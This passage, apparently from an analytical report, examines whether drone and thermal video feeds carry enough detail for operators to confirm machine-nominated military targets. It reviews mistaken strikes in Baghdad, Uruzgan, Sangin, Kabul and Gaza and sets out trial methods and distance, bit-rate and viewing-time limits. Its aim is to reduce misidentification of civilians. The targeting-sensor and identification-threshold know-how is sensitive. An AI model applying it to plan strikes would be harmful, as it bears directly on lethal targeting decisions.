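| Three seconds of 64 by 64 video at 30 frames per second | 21 by 21 m | 5.2 Mb | 2.6 s |

Sending an unaltered cut-out for every nomination would add little to the load on the link, and even a full frame takes only about two seconds to send. The ground software can stretch the cut-out's narrow temperature range across all the shades on the screen, which would make the vehicle that is 40 levels warmer than the road stand out. Limited bit rate is therefore a weak reason for asking an operator to confirm a parked vehicle from a badly compressed picture alone.

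Compressed cut-outs can be smaller still. In one test in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), face photographs 168 pixels across took up 980 bytes each, and software matched them with an error rate of about 0.1 percent. But a cut-out restores only detail that the encoder removed, not detail that the camera missed, and the example camera puts 168 pixels across a face only at about 15 metres or closer.

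A short clip is worth the extra data when the target is a person, because a person's role is much harder to judge from a still. If the link cannot carry 30 frames per second, the system can send the small cut-out at five frames per second, which takes about 0.3 Mb/s and can still show the person from several sides as they turn.

When the camera is the limit, the operator needs new measurements. Flying closer, from 5 kilometres away to 2.5, increases the number of pixels on the vehicle from 80 to about 320. If each kilometre of air passes 80 percent of the contrast, the share that reaches the camera also rises from 33 to 57 percent. But a closer pass takes time and may expose the aircraft or alert the people below.

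A second sensor can show things that no amount of thermal detail would, such as whether a vehicle carries a red cross. Software can merge the two pictures into one. *The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* (Bittner, Schill and colleagues, 2017) examined how this technique affects viewers. A merged picture is convenient, but operators should be able to switch back to the separate ones, because otherwise they cannot tell which sensor a doubtful mark came from.

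If none of this is possible, the system can at least warn the operator that the picture lacks enough detail. It has the distance, the number of pixels and the bit rate, and can estimate the contrast. For the vehicle seen through haze at five kilometres, it could show that trained soldiers would identify such a target about 27 percent of the time. The operator also needs a "cannot tell" answer separate from "reject", because with only yes and no, the operator has to guess whenever the picture is unclear.

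Hofer and Böhme suggest software that detects miscompressions, so that the system can warn the viewer or compress the picture again at a higher bit rate. The aircraft is a good place to run this check because it has the original picture. It could decode its own transmission, compare the two pictures with a method like that of Ryou and colleagues, and flag a nominated vehicle whose appearance had changed. This would require computing power, and the method would have to be adapted to infrared.

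### Should the software carry more of the judgement?

Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 nominations, and an operator with a poor feed can tell a missile vehicle from a van 70 percent of the time (both figures are invented). If the operator's answer always prevails, correct decisions fall from 90 to 70, so it seems perverse to let the operator overrule the software.

Even when the operator objects, the software is probably right. If the two make their errors independently, the chance that a vehicle the operator calls a van is in fact a missile vehicle is:

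(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

On accuracy alone, a commander forced to choose between the software and an operator who objects should go with the software. But this leaves a 21 percent chance that the vehicle is a civilian van, far more than the slight doubt at which the Red Cross commentary requires more information. The operator would object in 34 of the 100 cases, including seven of the ten vans. A closer pass over those 34 vehicles could therefore catch most of the software's errors, even though the operator is mediocre at identifying vehicles on this feed.

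That benefit depends on the operator judging the picture rather than the label. An operator who has learned that the software has better data may stop objecting, and then the 34 warnings disappear along with the seven vans. The two judgements are never fully independent, because both start from the same camera. A decoy with the right heat pattern can fool both the software and an operator looking at the cut-out.

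The 90 percent figure is a weak point in the case for the software because it is an average. The software could reach it by correctly identifying 99 percent of large, hot targets and only 63 percent of small, faint ones, if the small, faint ones made up a quarter of the total. Compression is also most likely to remove small, faint targets from the operator's feed, so the operator would rely on the software most where it is least reliable. The criticism from Bouwmans and colleagues that tests rarely measure how hard the input was applies here. A commander who wants to rely more on the software's judgement needs its error rate for targets as faint as the one in question. If the operator could not see the deciding feature, the record should describe the result as a machine identification, not a human confirmation.

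## What part did image quality play in mistaken strikes?

Poor image quality contributed to several of the best-known mistaken strikes. In most of them, somebody also had information that could have stopped the attack but misread it or failed to pass it on. According to the published accounts, people picked out the target in every case below. The cases therefore show how people read images under pressure, but not how well an operator checks a target nominated by a machine.

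### Baghdad, 2007: a lens at a street corner

On 12 July 2007, two American Apache helicopters were supporting soldiers who had come under fire in the New Baghdad district. The crews saw a group of men, reported five or six people with AK-47s, and received permission to fire. One man then leaned round a corner with a long object that pointed towards an American Humvee, and a gunner called out that he had a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. The object was a camera with a telephoto lens, and the man was Namir Noor-Eldeen, a Reuters photographer. The helicopters killed him, his colleague Saeed Chmagh and several others. They also fired on a van that stopped to help Chmagh, wounding two children inside whom the crews had not noticed.

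The gunner's sight on an Apache has a daylight television camera and a thermal camera, and the published footage is black and white. The U.S. Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes stills from it. One, from about a minute before Noor-Eldeen reached the corner, is labelled "possible cameras with telephoto lens". The stills of him at the corner are labelled "probable telephoto lens". The investigators chose these tentative words even though they could study still frames at length and had the Canon camera that soldiers recovered from the scene. This suggests that the picture probably lacked the detail a gunner would have needed to be sure within seconds, although a gunner watching live had the advantage of seeing movement.

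The crew checked the gunner's identification. Washington Examiner's *Military Investigation Matches What Is Seen On Baghdad Strike Tape*, a commentary that defends the crews, quotes the Army's account that the pilot looked at the gunner's picture, then glanced outside and found the man "without optics". The glance outside could add very little. For a person with normal eyesight to make out one dark and one light bar, the pair must span about 0.58 milliradians, more than four times what the example camera needs. By Adomeit's criteria for hand-held objects, the naked eye has an even chance of telling a weapon from civilian equipment at about 120 metres, and the helicopters were presumably much further away. The pilot also already knew what the gunner believed he had seen.

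Accounts of the case often treat two objects as one. NewsOne reported that investigators had concluded that the supposed RPG was a lens and that the camera had looked like an AK-47. That is right about the object at the corner, but the Army also labeled an RPG and a rifle in the hands of other men in its stills, and its photographs from the scene show an RPG-7 and an AK-47. WikiLeaks, which published the footage in 2010, came to doubt that the long object was an RPG and thought it might have been a tripod.

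The crews already had permission to fire because of the rifles, which limits how much a better picture could have changed. It would have corrected the call about the man at the corner, which made the threat seem immediate. The Army concluded that the crews had followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Army's investigator recommended that journalists wear identifying vests and that troops be told when journalists are working nearby. Unlike such a warning, a vest helps only if the camera can show its colour or lettering.

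The same mistake can happen without a video link. During a firefight in Baghdad in 2005, American soldiers shot at an unmarked car, killing a Reuters sound technician and wounding a cameraman. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded the soldiers had mistaken a camera sticking out of the car for an RPG.

### Uruzgan, 2010: more than three hours of video

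The strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 is the most useful case because investigators recorded what many people saw on the same video. American special forces and Afghan troops had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. A soldier noticed headlights in the distance, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship found the vehicles. A Predator drone then followed the vehicles, which became a convoy of three, for more than three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them. The people in the vehicles were civilians. The strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

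Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and its sequel, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, reconstruct the night from the interviews and transcripts of Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the Army. The gunship's infrared camera showed people as hot spots but could not show whether women or children were among them, so the gunship's commander asked the Predator crew to look. The Predator pilot reported that people were "definitely carrying objects" but he could not tell what they were. When he said he hoped one object was a rifle, the camera operator replied that it might be a warm patch where the man had been sitting.

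The Predator flew at 13,000 to 14,000 feet, or about four kilometres. If that was roughly its distance from the vehicles, each pixel of the example camera would have covered 27 centimetres, more than the size of Adomeit's standard hand-held object. An operator would need each pixel to cover no more than 3.4 centimetres to have an even chance of telling a weapon from civilian equipment.

The Predator's camera was much better than the example camera, at least later in the morning. The crew debated the make of the vehicles at length and at one point noted a grille with seven slots. Assuming the slots spanned 60 centimetres, counting them required each pixel to cover about 4.3 centimetres or less. At 4.3 centimetres, Adomeit's criteria give better than even odds of seeing that someone is carrying an object, but less than even odds of telling whether it is a weapon. The pilot's report from the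 night also falls between seeing an object and identifying it as a weapon. The grille comparison overstates how well the feed could show a carried object, because a parked vehicle's grille has strong contrast and survives compression much better than something in a moving man's hands.

Geographical Imaginations also repeats an estimate that the feed at full magnification was close to 20/200 vision, which counts as legal blindness in the United States. Visual acuity describes an eye at a given distance from a chart, so for a video feed the figure depends on the zoom and on how close the viewer sits to the screen. The estimate may still convey how the infrared picture felt to watch.

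Much of what the crew missed was outside the frame. When the camera was zoomed in enough to show people, the picture usually included only the leading pickup and part of the next vehicle. The passengers visible in the pickup's open back were men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, so a higher-resolution image of the same view would not have shown them.

One survivor recalled that men and women both got out to pray at dawn. The camera operator saw the prayers and said this was what the Taliban did, and nobody reported a woman. Infrared would have hidden the colour of the women's clothes. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present.

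Analysts in Florida, called screeners, did report seeing children on the feed. At 5:36 they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The drone crew in Nevada disputed this, and the camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot then told the ground team about two "possible" children, although the messages contained no such qualification when an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators. The crew later described the children as adolescents, and by the time of the strike the reported number had fallen to one.

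The screeners were more accurate about the children than the people they disagreed with in Nevada, even though the screeners had the poorer video. Compression and distribution over several networks had degraded it, and they complained about the quality. They did, however, have more people watching and no part in the conversation with the ground team. They still made errors, and when asked at about 7:30 they counted 21 men and no women.

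The crew was also inconsistent about weapons. The pilot first told investigators that there had been about 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then that the crew had seen about 30 weapons, and finally that the screeners had definitely identified one or perhaps two. McHale counted three positive identifications in the whole period. In an area where many men own rifles, three sightings among some two dozen people over three and a half hours are weak evidence of an attack, even if all three were correct.

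Other mistakes had nothing to do with resolution. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the gunship found them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. By 7:10 the screeners had concluded that the convoy was leaving the area. They told the crew twice, but the pilot did not pass this on. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special operations task force from another base, pressed for a strike because he believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod. An icon in the corner of his video showed that they were heading southwest. When investigators pointed it out, he said he had missed it.

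Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, called the same feed "fairly poor" but correctly concluded that it showed no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent. He also reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such a picture must be fairly young. His headquarters decided to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know this and ordered the attack. The commander had no video because his team had left its receiver behind. He relied on what the drone crew told him and on intercepted Taliban radio messages, which he matched to the convoy's movements without knowing where the speakers were.

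McHale wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the convoy was not a threat. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) lists communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, but not image quality.

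### Sangin, 2011: which way were they firing?

On 6 April 2011, a Predator missile killed two American servicemen, Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and the Navy medic Benjamin Rast, near Sangin in Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* draws on the Pentagon's 381-page investigation. The drone crew was using an infrared camera to search for fighters who had ambushed a Marine platoon. Three men lying in a poppy field appeared as "fuzzy blobs" on the pilot's black-and-white screen, and at first he warned that they might be animals. Then he saw muzzle flashes and took the men for the enemy.

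Nobody could have told from such blobs whether the men were Marines. Based on the Army's nine-role experiment, the example camera would have to be within about 460 metres to give an operator an even chance of identifying a still figure, but a Predator normally flies several kilometres up. A man lying in a field also shows less of his clothing and equipment than the actors in that experiment did.

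But the video did show which way the men were firing. An analyst in Indiana noticed that the shots went west, away from the Marines on the road. He first typed that the three men were friendly, then retracted that and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he still maintained that they were firing west. A mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California thought the men were firing east. They asked him to check again and did not tell the drone crew about his doubts. When the pilot watched the recording afterwards, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road and could not understand how he had seen the opposite.

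The pilot had expected to find insurgents firing at Marines. The lieutenant on the ground had reported that all his men were on the road or within 50 yards (46 metres) of it, but some were more than 200 yards away. With a correct position report, the same blobs would have looked like Marines returning fire. The battalion had also recently changed its procedures so that comments from distant analysts would not delay strikes. About eight minutes passed between the pilot's report of muzzle flashes and the order to fire.

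The investigation attributed the deaths to "miscommunications" and found nobody culpably negligent. NBC News had reported early on, and Stars and Stripes repeated, that Marines mistook infrared "hot spots" on the drone's video for the enemy, which made the picture seem to be at fault.

### Kabul, 2021: the wrong white car

On 29 August 2021, an American drone struck a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The Corolla's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. American forces had been looking for a white Corolla that they linked to a planned attack, and had watched Ahmadi's for hours.

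Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike for the Pentagon, later said that the operators had never tracked the car they were looking for, according to The Intercept (2021). They had identified the car correctly in the engineers' sense, since it was a white Corolla. But that model may be the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, so the match was almost no evidence that they had the right car. A readable number plate would have helped only if they had known the right number.

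Ahmadi's errands looked suspicious to people who expected a bomber. He and his colleagues had loaded containers into the car, and reporters later found that the containers were probably full of water. An aerial camera can show a man lifting a heavy container, but not what is in it.

The video did show at least one child in the area about two minutes before the launch, according to The New York Times' *Video Footage Showed at Least 1 Child Near Site Minutes Before Drone* (2021). Said thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how forces check for civilians beforehand. His full report is classified, so a calculation like the one for Uruzgan isn't possible.

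In a similar case, American reviewers extensively studied video of a strike on a vehicle in Somalia on 1 April 2018 and concluded that it had killed a woman and a child. Before the strike, people had disagreed about how many passengers were in the vehicle, but no one pursued the disagreement.

### Gaza, 2024 and 2025: a logo and a camera

The clearest case of missing detail is from Gaza, where Israeli drones hit three vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen one after another on the night of 1 April 2024, killing seven aid workers. The vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs. The Israeli military said afterwards that the drone's camera could not show the logo in the dark, which is plausible for a thermal camera.

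The charity had agreed its route with the military, but the details did not reach the people running the strike. With those details, they would have depended less on seeing the logo. They believed that gunmen from an aid truck had moved into the cars, and one operator apparently mistook a bag for a rifle. Even then, a visible logo might have stopped the strike, because the operators would have had to explain why a charity's car was a target. The military dismissed two officers and said that the strike had broken its own procedures.

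In an attack on Nasser Hospital in southern Gaza on 25 August 2025, Israeli forces recognised a camera but were wrong about whose it was, whereas the American crew in Baghdad had failed to recognise one. The attack killed about 20 people, including five journalists. The military said that troops had targeted a camera that Hamas was using to watch them. Reuters investigated and found that the camera in the military's drone footage belonged to Reuters, and that one of its journalists had long used it at the hospital.

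### Sorting the causes

The table separates the information that people lacked or overlooked in the five cases with the fullest accounts.

| Strike | Detail missing from the picture | Detail shown but missed or discounted | Facts no picture could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, 2007 | What the man at the corner was holding | None clearly established | That journalists were working in the area |
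| Uruzgan, 2010 | Most objects in people's hands; passengers outside the frame | Children; the convoy's direction | Who was speaking on the intercepted radio |
| Sangin, 2011 | Uniforms and equipment | The direction of fire | The platoon's actual positions |
| Kabul, 2021 | None clearly established | A child near the target | Whether this was the car in the intelligence reports; what the containers held |
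| Gaza, 2024 | The roof logos | None clearly established | That the military had approved the route |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in fairly. A reviewer who knows that a child died will search each frame for a child and can replay the same two seconds many times. The operator did not know what to look for and had to watch the rest of the scene too. So some details counted as "missed" may have been visible only to someone who already knew what to look for. The children in Uruzgan and the direction of fire in Sangin are stronger examples, because analysts reported both before the strikes.

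A marked vest or a logo made of material that shows up in infrared would also let a camera record someone's status. Sharing the charity's route would have given the same protection without changing the camera.

### Would better cameras have prevented the strikes?

One reading of these cases is that poor imagery made the errors possible, because people are more likely to see what they expect in a blurred picture. The best evidence for this is the behaviour of the helicopter crews in Uruzgan. They arrived believing that dozens of Taliban were about to overrun an American team they knew well, but they stopped firing when they saw bright clothing. If the Predator crew had seen the same colours at the dawn prayer, the attack might never have happened.

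On the other reading, expectation, haste and missing information would have caused the strikes even with better cameras. The Sangin strike supports this, because the video showed the direction of fire and several people mistook it for the opposite direction. So does the Uruzgan strike, where the crew with the best picture resisted reports of children, while a lawyer with a poor picture advised against a strike. The crew also treated missing evidence as incriminating. When no weapons were visible, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. He might have said the same if a sharper picture had shown men without rifles.

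The official findings mostly favour this second reading, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The investigators' job was to examine what people did and which rules applied, and they could recommend training or a new procedure straight away. If every crew works with the same limited camera, investigators can come to see its limits as normal and not list them as a cause. Drone crews, however, have a reason to blame the picture rather than their own actions.

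The evidence suggests that each reading explains a different step. Image quality largely determined whether people could identify an object or a marking, as in Baghdad and in Gaza in 2024. It had much less influence on what they did when they were unsure. In Uruzgan and Sangin, somebody said that the picture was unclear or pointed out something that did not fit, but the doubt did not reach the person who could stop the strike. In Kabul, even a perfect view of the car would not have corrected the main error.

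A better camera can also make a wrong belief more convincing. The Uruzgan crew could see the vehicles well enough to discuss their wheels and grilles, but these details did not show whether the passengers were fighters. The ground commander chose not to bring a receiver partly because he knew people with large colour screens were watching on his behalf.

In Uruzgan, radio intercepts led everyone to expect an attack before anyone had a clear view of the vehicles, and each ambiguous movement then seemed to confirm that one was coming. A machine's nomination could have the same effect. The comparison is imperfect, because a nomination comes with a marked object and perhaps a score, and operators may trust software more or less than an intercepted voice.

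### What reviews of many strikes add

In December 2021, The New York Times published a study of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. In these records, the military attributed only about 4 percent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites they visited, reporters judged misidentification a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

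The two percentages cover different sets of strikes, so the gap does not measure the military's error rate, but it suggests that a review based mainly on the original video can repeat the original mistake. If the live video did not show enough to tell a family from a group of fighters, the recording will not either, so reviewers need witnesses or evidence from the ground. Many of the people killed were indoors, where a sharper aerial camera would not have shown them.

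Larry Lewis, a researcher who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, has long argued that forces should treat misidentification as a separate problem from collateral damage. Estimates of how far a blast will reach do not protect a civilian whom the crew has mistaken for the target. Using classified data, Lewis also found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by manned aircraft. Since drones can watch for hours, this is some evidence that more video alone does not prevent mistakes. But drones and manned aircraft may have flown different missions, and outsiders cannot check the data.

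The cases that become public are also a selected sample. Apart from the strikes in Uruzgan and Somalia, those described here either involved news agency staff, American servicemen or foreign aid workers, or took place in a city full of reporters. In Baghdad, the footage also leaked. When a strike kills people in a remote valley and nobody visits the site, the record may list them as fighters. Mistakes may be especially hard to recognise when the picture was poorest, because the recording contains nothing that contradicts the crew.

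There is also no comparable public record of operators who looked at an equally poor feed and correctly held fire or identified a fighter. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how much the risk of a mistaken strike rises as the picture gets worse. Experiments can estimate how often people misidentify what they see, but they do not reproduce the radio traffic, fear for troops on the ground and pressure to act that investigators found in Uruzgan and Sangin.

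## How can a reviewer tell whether a feed supports confirmation?

A reviewer can test a feed by showing trained observers video that has passed through the operator's own camera, link and screen, and counting how often they mistake a non-target for a target. A model can roughly predict the result and narrow down what to test, but it can't replace the trial because V50 has to come from an experiment. The result applies only to the distinction and equipment tested, so the reviewer has to define both beforehand.

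### Defining the choice and the equipment

The reviewer needs a task specific enough to test, such as "tell a missile support vehicle from a large civilian van, at night, from 45 degrees above", rather than "identify military vehicles". The objects that the operator must tell apart from real targets should include whatever the software nominates by mistake, so its record of past errors is a good place to start.

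The set also depends on where the unit operates. Melfi and David, in *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, warn American soldiers that misidentification is increasing in Eastern Europe because more allied T-72s and BMPs (Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicles) now operate there. An operator who can tell a T-72 from every other tank still has to tell an allied T-72 from an enemy one. The two may differ only in markings or added equipment. If the feed cannot show these differences at any permitted distance, it cannot support that confirmation, and the reviewer does not need to check further.

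The reviewer then records everything between the scene and the operator's eye: the camera and its zoom, the distance and viewing angle, the onboard processing, the encoder settings, the bit rate, the frame rate, the typical data loss, and the screen. The trial should use the worst combination of these conditions that the rules allow. Good results at five kilometres with a fast link and at two kilometres with a slow one do not show what an operator can identify at five kilometres with a slow link.

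*New Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Drone Sensing*, a proposal from the standards organisation ASTM, also tests the whole chain. It measures how sharp the drone's picture is when the operator sees it at the control station, and counts any assistive software as part of the system. Sharpness alone is not enough to support confirmation, though, because compression can remove a faint vehicle while leaving a crisp test chart almost intact.

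Suppliers may offer a general video-quality score instead. A common one, PSNR, measures how much pixel values differ from the original's. *Objective Video Quality Assessment Method for Recognition Tasks*, a project description from AGH, a Polish university, calls such scores inappropriate for recognition tasks. Losing a rifle from the image changes very few pixels, so it barely affects the score.

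### Using a model to plan the trial

Once the chain is documented, an engineer can calculate the TTP value on target for each distance and contrast, and estimate V50 from a similar group of objects. The engineer can then predict where performance will start to fall, and the trial needs most of its images there.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs recommend five distances over which the predicted probability ranges from high to very low. They warn against judging a system only on close-range images, because mistakes, lucky guesses and other influences can distort any single result. Using several distances also lets the reviewer fit a curve and find V50, which a single distance does not allow.

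The standard calculation is for a still picture. *Tactical Seeability*, a Brigham Young University project that began in 2008, found no existing way to predict an operator's success with video, so it extended the TTP metric to do this. The method calculates the metric for an imaginary object at a point on the ground, then scales the result according to how much the picture is moving. The researchers also wanted to account for where the object appears in the frame. They used the metric to plan flight paths that would give operators a better view. A prediction made for a steady camera may be too optimistic for one that is panning.

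### How the US Army's laboratory tests observers

The Perception Lab at the US Army's night-vision directorate tests people with new sensors. It usually studies how distance, blur, noise, wavelength and image processing affect detection, recognition and identification, according to *Human perception testing methodology for evaluating EO/IR imaging systems* (Monfort, Familoni and colleagues, 2018).

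The nine-role experiment on people is a useful model for a confirmation trial. Boettcher and colleagues report that the briefing and the qualifying test, which gave feedback after each answer, took less than an hour. In the main test, each level of blur included all nine roles but only half of the 32 variations in clothing and props, which reduced fatigue and made the clips harder to memorize. The researchers also encouraged observers to take breaks.

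By 2018 the laboratory was revising its methods. Monfort and colleagues discuss better training, accounting for fatigue, better ways to assess performance, and more advice from research psychologists on experimental design. They also mention short deadlines and limited resources, constraints a reviewer is likely to share.

The ITU also has a civilian standard for this kind of test. *Subjective video quality assessment methods for recognition tasks* (2016) covers video in which a viewer has to recognise something specific, such as a face, an object or a number. The ITU lists surveillance, robot control and remote decision-making among its uses, all of which are closer to confirmation than rating a film's visual appeal is.

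### Adapting the test to a fielded feed

The Army's observers viewed blurred images, but an operator confirming a target sees video that has also been compressed. The reviewer should therefore start with high-quality recordings, reduce the detail and contrast to match each distance, and run the result through the system's actual encoder at each permitted bit rate. Archived drone video is a poor starting point because compression has already removed detail and the reviewer has no original to compare it with.

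The reviewer should test the feed on the screen the unit uses, with the same lighting and viewing distance. In older US Navy experiments, Hemingway found that people needed at least 10 scan lines across a vehicle and an image larger than 14 minutes of arc to have a high chance of identifying it. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 14 minutes of arc is about 2.4 millimetres on the screen. A nine-pixel vehicle falls slightly below that size on a monitor with 0.25-millimetre pixels, unless the operator enlarges it.

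Laboratory images can also be clearer than an operator's feed. Boettcher and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their images to show as many shades as possible on the person and the weapon. If a drone's automatic settings adjust the image for a hot engine elsewhere in the frame, the operator sees fewer shades on the person.

Clips should be as long as the views operators normally get, and observers should be able to replay them only if operators can. A trial with still images would make most feeds look worse than they are. A clip in which a man turns to show all four sides would overstate the performance of a feed that usually shows people from behind.

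Observers also need to see the same objects in clear images. Suppose a group choosing between two vehicles scores 90 percent on clear clips and 65 percent on the fielded feed. The observers know the vehicles, so the drop comes from the feed's picture quality. If the group instead scores 68 percent on the clear clips and 65 percent on the feed, most of the problem is lack of skill, and a better camera would not help until the observers had learned the vehicles. The second result is quite possible in practice. Melfi and David write that most soldiers and drone operators are unfamiliar with Soviet-designed vehicles.

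Observers should not see the software's label or score, so that the test measures what they can identify from the picture alone. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs even separate observers from the test site so that they have only the sensor's imagery.

### Look-alikes and the "cannot tell" answer

A Navy experiment shows how much the choice of non-targets and permitted answers can change the result. The Navy was developing an anti-ship missile that would send its picture to an operator, who might have to identify the target before an attack. Whitehurst and Grossman (1980), in *Effects of Image Exposure Time and Size on Ship Identification on Television*, tested twelve aircrew with videotaped scale models of eleven ships, one of which was the target throughout. Each trial showed the target, two other warships and two merchant ships, one at a time in random order, for two, four or six seconds each.

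The researchers told the aircrew that saying "target" while a ship was on the screen meant committing to attack it. The aircrew could stay silent if they felt uncertain. After seeing all five ships, they had to press a button for the one they thought was the target, even if they were guessing. The table combines the three viewing times, so each image size has 360 trials.

| Image size | No free answer | Free answers: right / wrong | Forced answers: right / wrong |
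|---|---|---|---|
| 7 television lines | 318 | 21 / 21 | 166 / 194 |
| 10 television lines | 115 | 223 / 22 | 316 / 44 |
| 13 television lines | 74 | 262 / 24 | 330 / 30 |

With the smallest images, letting aircrew stay silent cut the number of wrong choices from 194 to 21. But half of the answers they did give were wrong, even though they knew that each answer meant an attack. A "cannot tell" option therefore prevents many mistakes but does not make the remaining answers reliable.

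At seven lines, the forced answers were right 46 percent of the time, well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, so the picture still contained some useful information that the free answers did not show. A reviewer can collect both kinds of answer from the same trial, as the Navy did. The forced answers measure what operators can identify from the picture, while the free answers are closer to what they would do with it.

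Of the 194 wrong forced choices at seven lines, 184 were warships and ten were merchant ships, although both appeared equally often. With merchant ships as the only alternatives, the same feed would have looked far better. A confirmation trial therefore needs lookalikes, such as a van with the missile vehicle's outline or a man carrying a pipe on his shoulder, as well as a family car and a man with empty hands.

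Individual aircrew also differed greatly in their willingness to answer. With the largest images and two seconds per ship, one observer correctly identified the target in 20 percent of trials and another in all of them. The first gave few answers, but two thirds of them were right, so poor identification alone doesn't explain the low score. In *How to Assess Human Visual Performance on an Operational Task*, Hanton, Sunde and colleagues suggest recording false alarms, response times and confidence along with correct identifications, which helps separate caution from poor vision.

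### A choice between two vehicles

Suppose an operator has to tell missile support vehicles from civilian vans, and a reviewer has measured V50 for exactly that choice. The software wrongly nominates 100 vans. The table shows how many of them the operator would accept at different levels of detail.

| TTP value on target | Share identified from the picture | Expected accuracy | Vans accepted if errors fall evenly | Vans accepted if the operator accepts every unclear case |
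|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of V50 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 40 | 78 |
| Equal to V50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30 | 55 |
| Twice V50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 18 | 28 |
| Clear image | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |

At V50, the image is detailed enough for the operator to decide in half of the cases. The operator gets 90 percent of those right, because people make careless errors even with clear images. In the other half, the operator guesses and is right half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70.

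These figures assume that the laboratory's 90 percent limit also applies in the field and that the operator has no other information. They also require a V50 measured for this particular choice rather than for a set of tanks.

The most important assumption is that the operator mistakes vans for missile vehicles as often as the reverse. An operator who trusts the software and accepts every unclear case would accept 55 of the 100 vans as missile vehicles at V50, not 30. One who rejects every unclear case would accept only five vans, but would also reject 55 of every 100 real missile vehicles. Reviewers therefore need separate error rates for targets and non-targets.

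The last row shows how a demonstration on clear video can mislead. Observers in the demonstration get 90 percent right, so a reviewer might expect ten of the 100 vans to be wrongly accepted. If the fielded feed provides only half of V50, 40 are wrongly accepted, or 78 if the operator accepts when unsure. This can happen even with equally skilled observers, because the demonstration did not test the feed they would use in the field.

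A small trial can also mislead. If observers accept none of 30 vans, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be 10 percent, because at that rate they would correctly reject all 30 about 4 percent of the time. With 100 independent judgements and a measured rate of 30 percent, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Repeated answers from the same person, or to the same clip, provide less information than the same number of independent judgements.

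Using the real mix of nominations makes the problem worse, because if 90 percent are correct, a trial of 100 clips contains only ten non-targets. The reviewer can include more non-targets and adjust the totals afterwards, but observers who see many false nominations may become more suspicious than operators who rarely see one.

### Turning results into operating limits

Someone with authority over the strikes must decide how many wrong acceptances are tolerable. The trial can then show how much detail that requires. Suppose a commander requires 82 percent accuracy, which corresponds to a TTP value of twice V50. If V50 for the missile vehicle and the van is 12 (an invented value), the TTP value on target must be at least 24.

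With 30 percent contrast and no loss in the air, the example camera provides about 39 cycles per milliradian, so the maximum distance for a three-metre vehicle is 39 × 3 / 24, or 4.9 kilometres. If each kilometre of air passes 80 percent of the contrast, the limit falls to about 3.3 kilometres. A single distance in the manual would be wrong for at least one of these conditions, so the manual's limit should vary with visibility or assume the worst permitted weather.

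These distances do not yet account for compression. The reviewer finds the minimum bit rate by testing images at the maximum distance and lowering the rate until accuracy falls below the requirement. In the Homeland Security tests, a higher bit rate did little to help viewers identify objects carried in near darkness, so the reviewer would also have to set a minimum light level.

The Navy results also support a minimum viewing time. With ten-line images, the aircrew correctly called the target in 39 percent of trials after two seconds per ship, 72 percent after four and 75 percent after six. Whitehurst and Grossman concluded that four seconds was close to the best viewing time, but did not know how stress, vibration or a poorer picture would change that figure. With seven-line images, more time did not help.

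Because distance, bit rate and data loss change during a flight, software has to compare the live feed with the limits. If the feed doesn't meet them, the control station can disable the accept button and treat the nomination as rejected until the aircraft moves closer or the link recovers. A warning alone is weaker protection, because an operator can dismiss it. The log should store the feed's condition with each decision so that a reviewer can check whether the feed met the limits.

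### Is there a published minimum?

A web search turned up no published US, UK or NATO requirement that sets a minimum image quality for confirming a target. One may still exist in targeting doctrine, a command's own procedures or classified instructions. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction leaves the requirements for positive identification to each command, so any US minimum may differ between regions.

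The nearest published rule, in US DOD's *Unmanned Systems Interoperability Profile (USIP) 1* (2008), covers video in general. It required unmanned aircraft to produce video of at least level 3 on a military scale of formats, and to compress it by less than "28/56:1". At 56:1, the 1280 by 720 format needs about 6 megabits per second, three times what the example link carries. The rule was meant to improve quality and let different systems exchange video while saving bandwidth. It doesn't account for the distance to the target, so a feed could meet it and still show a vehicle as four pixels.

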